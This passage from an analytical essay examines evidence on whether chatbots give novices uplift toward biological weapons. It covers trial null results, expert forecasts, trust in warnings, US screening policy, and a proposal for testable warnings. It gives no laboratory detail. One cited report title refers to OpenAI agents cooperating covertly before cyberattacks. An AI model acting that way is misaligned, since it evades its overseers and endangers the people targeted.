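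We can estimate how long a null result stays useful by comparing three numbers, which are the uplift that would cause concern, the largest uplift the trial can't exclude, and how fast uplift is growing:

time left = (worrying uplift − largest uplift not excluded) ÷ growth in uplift per year

The upper end of the laboratory trial's 95% interval was a gain of about seven percentage points, three short of the roughly ten that Righetti sets as the threshold for his own warning. If uplift was growing by six points a year, the upper end would have reached that threshold in half a year, and the result would have been out of date at about the time the paper came out.

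Nobody has measured how fast uplift grows, because that would take at least two comparable trials. If the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected for repeat trials are right, and success with the web alone stays the same, uplift will grow by one or two points a year and the result will hold for roughly two years. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models had stopped making several of the mistakes that held novices back, so much faster growth is plausible. The result may have held for anything from a few months to a couple of years.

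The same calculation shows why small trials settle so little. If a trial can't rule out a worrying effect even for the model it tested, it offers no reassurance, even before newer models come out.

### From one model to the next

A trial measures a particular combination of model, people, task and time. Anyone who uses the result as evidence about the next model assumes that the new model changes little. That assumption is weakest when a task has several steps, because improvements on some steps may not show in the result until a model also helps with the step where people get stuck.

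In the laboratory trial, for example, ten people with models missed the main measure only because they had not completed the DNA task. If a newer model had helped all ten complete it, 14 of 77 people would have finished instead of four, raising the success rate from 5% to 18%. Even if it had helped only four of the ten, the number who finished would have doubled. An improvement in one kind of advice could therefore turn a null result into a large effect, even if the models hardly changed in other ways.

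The opposite mistake is to assume that a positive result will hold for the next model. A developer may train that model to refuse more, or web search may improve and narrow the model's advantage. The gain may also be limited to the task that researchers tested. People with Opus 4 wrote much better plans than people without it, but a few months later, novices with Opus 4 were no more likely than those without it to finish the core laboratory tasks.

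Results from older models are still some evidence about newer ones. Anyone who expected chatbots to transform novices' laboratory work in 2025 now has reason to expect less from the models of 2026 than they did before. How much less depends on why the earlier models failed to help. RAND's teams complained of slow answers, errors and refusals, all of which can change with the next release. If the teams had failed because they couldn't get materials, a better chatbot might have made little difference.

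### A forecast that models overtook

A group of experts and forecasters produced something close to a warning tied to a capability level. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that risk would change if models reached certain capabilities.

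The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025, before the survey came out.

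Estimates don't seem to have risen fivefold after o3's result, although the experts' earlier answers implied that they would. When Parry and colleagues questioned 77 people for the institute's next survey, after the result was known, the median risk was still about 0.3%, even though they had defined the outbreak slightly more broadly. The groups were different, and some people may not have heard about o3. Others may have decided that the test mattered less once a model had passed it. Respondents also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers spanning a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%.

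Models passed the written test years earlier than specialists expected, but they gave novices far less help with laboratory work than forecasters expected. High scores were supposed to be alarming because of that practical help, so a warning based only on a test score would have come too early for novices. But if a warning had to wait for a laboratory trial, it might come too late, because trials take so long.

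### Whether anyone lost trust

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei blamed exaggerated warnings for a backlash, which he said became inevitable after "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top" in 2023 and 2024. He was writing about AI risk in general and cited no measurement of trust. ITIF, on the other side of the debate, had made a similar claim in 2024, writing that experts had become less worried about biology. Both accounts are plausible, but neither shows that people stopped believing those who gave the warnings.

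The best available evidence on whether the warnings lost credibility is indirect. Parry and colleagues surveyed specialists and practised forecasters. After learning the result of the laboratory trial, far more of them lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak than raised it, and their answers moved closer together. This shows that they took the null result seriously, but nobody asked them whether they would now give less weight to a warning from Amodei or Esvelt. Researchers could test this by showing people the same new warning with and without a reminder of what its author had said in 2023.

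A series of scientific reviews for governments also helps show which warnings fitted the models of their time, because it reassessed the risk as models changed. In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* said that general-purpose systems for biology "do not present a clear current threat", though future threats were hard to rule out. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* said that AI was lowering some barriers for both novices and experts. It also called the credibility of the risks a matter of "substantial debate", because nobody had published a test of how well novices did laboratory work with a chatbot's instructions.

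That October, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" but called the evidence "limited and contested". They were writing in an interim update, issued because they thought a yearly report could no longer keep pace with AI. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* went further, saying that controlled studies and new tests suggested models could give substantially more help than the internet alone. It called for larger studies to confirm this and mentioned one with results pending. The laboratory trial, which appears to be that study, came out the same month and found no significant difference on its main measure.

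These writers continued to raise the subject after the null results of 2024. Their warnings didn't become steadily more alarming, because "lowering some barriers" is a claim about the present and "could soon assist" is a forecast. Someone who compared only those two phrases might think the danger had receded during 2025, when models were improving quickly.

Warnings about biology also continued to get attention. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reported a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". This would be true of almost any model that is good at biology, so no trial could count against it. People were still making untestable claims like this after three years of argument about evidence.

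### US policy since 2025

Government decisions are a poor measure of whether officials still believed the warnings. President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, along with many of Biden's other policies, so the change of president explains the decision better than any uplift study does. Hong and colleagues cite a White House document from later in 2025 as one of several documents that treated AI-driven biological risk as important.

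The lack of a federal requirement for DNA screening was partly a failure to carry out a policy. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the Biden-era screening rule for federally funded researchers was due to take effect in April 2025. Trump's replacement order would have extended the requirement to researchers without federal money, but the deadline for a new framework passed without one. When Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill in February 2026 to make screening compulsory, no federal rule required it of anyone.

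This gap matters more than the argument over who was right in 2023. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought the yearly risk of a large epidemic would rise to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. With compulsory screening and stronger protection against people bypassing models' safeguards, the estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the original level. Transformer also reported that the administration had laid off nearly a quarter of the health department's staff, who would have to help contain an epidemic of any origin.

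The administration that had withdrawn Biden's order was more willing to act on hacking, a danger it found convincing. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, report that the government told Anthropic to restrict access to two new models because of their cyber capabilities. It later asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 while officials assessed it. Warnings about hacking may have had more effect partly because testers can show a model breaking into a computer.

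*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but didn't release it. Outsiders therefore can't check what it requires for biology, or what result would lead officials to act.

### A warning that could turn out wrong

People could have learned much more from the warnings of 2023 if each had named the worrying capability, the test that would show it, how far current models were from passing, and the date of the next check. Amodei's testimony had a capability and a rough date. With invented scores and a threshold borrowed from Righetti, a better version might have read like this:

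> Specialists gave us 20 steps that usually stop untrained people and that a day of web searching does not solve. With safeguards off, our current model reliably helps with 7 of them, up from 3 for last year's model. We would be alarmed if a model helped with 18 and if, in a trial with harmless materials, ten more novices in every hundred finished the laboratory work with the model than with the web alone. We think there is a 40% chance that such a model will exist by July 2026. We will publish our next score in January 2024 and every six months after that.

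RAND's and OpenAI's results would have been consistent with this warning, because a model that helps with 7 of 20 steps might well produce a null result. By 2025, the score might have risen above 18, just as o3 passed the virology test. The laboratory trial would then have shown that novices weren't getting the expected benefit, and Anthropic would have had to explain why. In July 2026, the company would have had to either run a new trial or admit that it couldn't say whether its forecast had come true.

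Trials may be too slow to run before every release. The quick score could cover each release, backed up by the twice-yearly trials that Righetti proposed in his post for METR. An open-weight model would still need its trial before release.

Safeguards also take months to build, so a single alarm level would come too late. Righetti therefore distinguishes the point at which a company should start work on them from the point at which they must be reliable. If filters took six months to build and the score rose by six steps a year, a company that needed them at 18 steps would have to start at 15.

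People will also argue about where to set the alarm level. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to novices counts as meaningful. In the forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose almost linearly, from 0.3% if 5% of novices with models finished the core tasks to 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did, so there is no obvious threshold. Any threshold is therefore partly a choice about how much risk to accept. But even a disputed number is more useful than the word "meaningful", because people who disagree about the right threshold can still agree on whether a model has crossed a given one.

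Publishing such results can be dangerous or even illegal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers who study how AI helps with weapons may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so they often use harmless stand-ins, and some of the evidence is classified. A total score reveals far less than a list of steps, but a public ranking could still help an attacker choose a model. For an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, it may be better to give governments the exact score and publish only whether the model is above the threshold.

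Journalists may leave out the details anyway. Most coverage dropped at least two of the four qualifications in Amodei's testimony, and the longer version has even more to cut. A company could make this less likely by putting the current score and the date of the next count in one short sentence, such as "The score is 7 steps out of 20 today, and the next count is in January."
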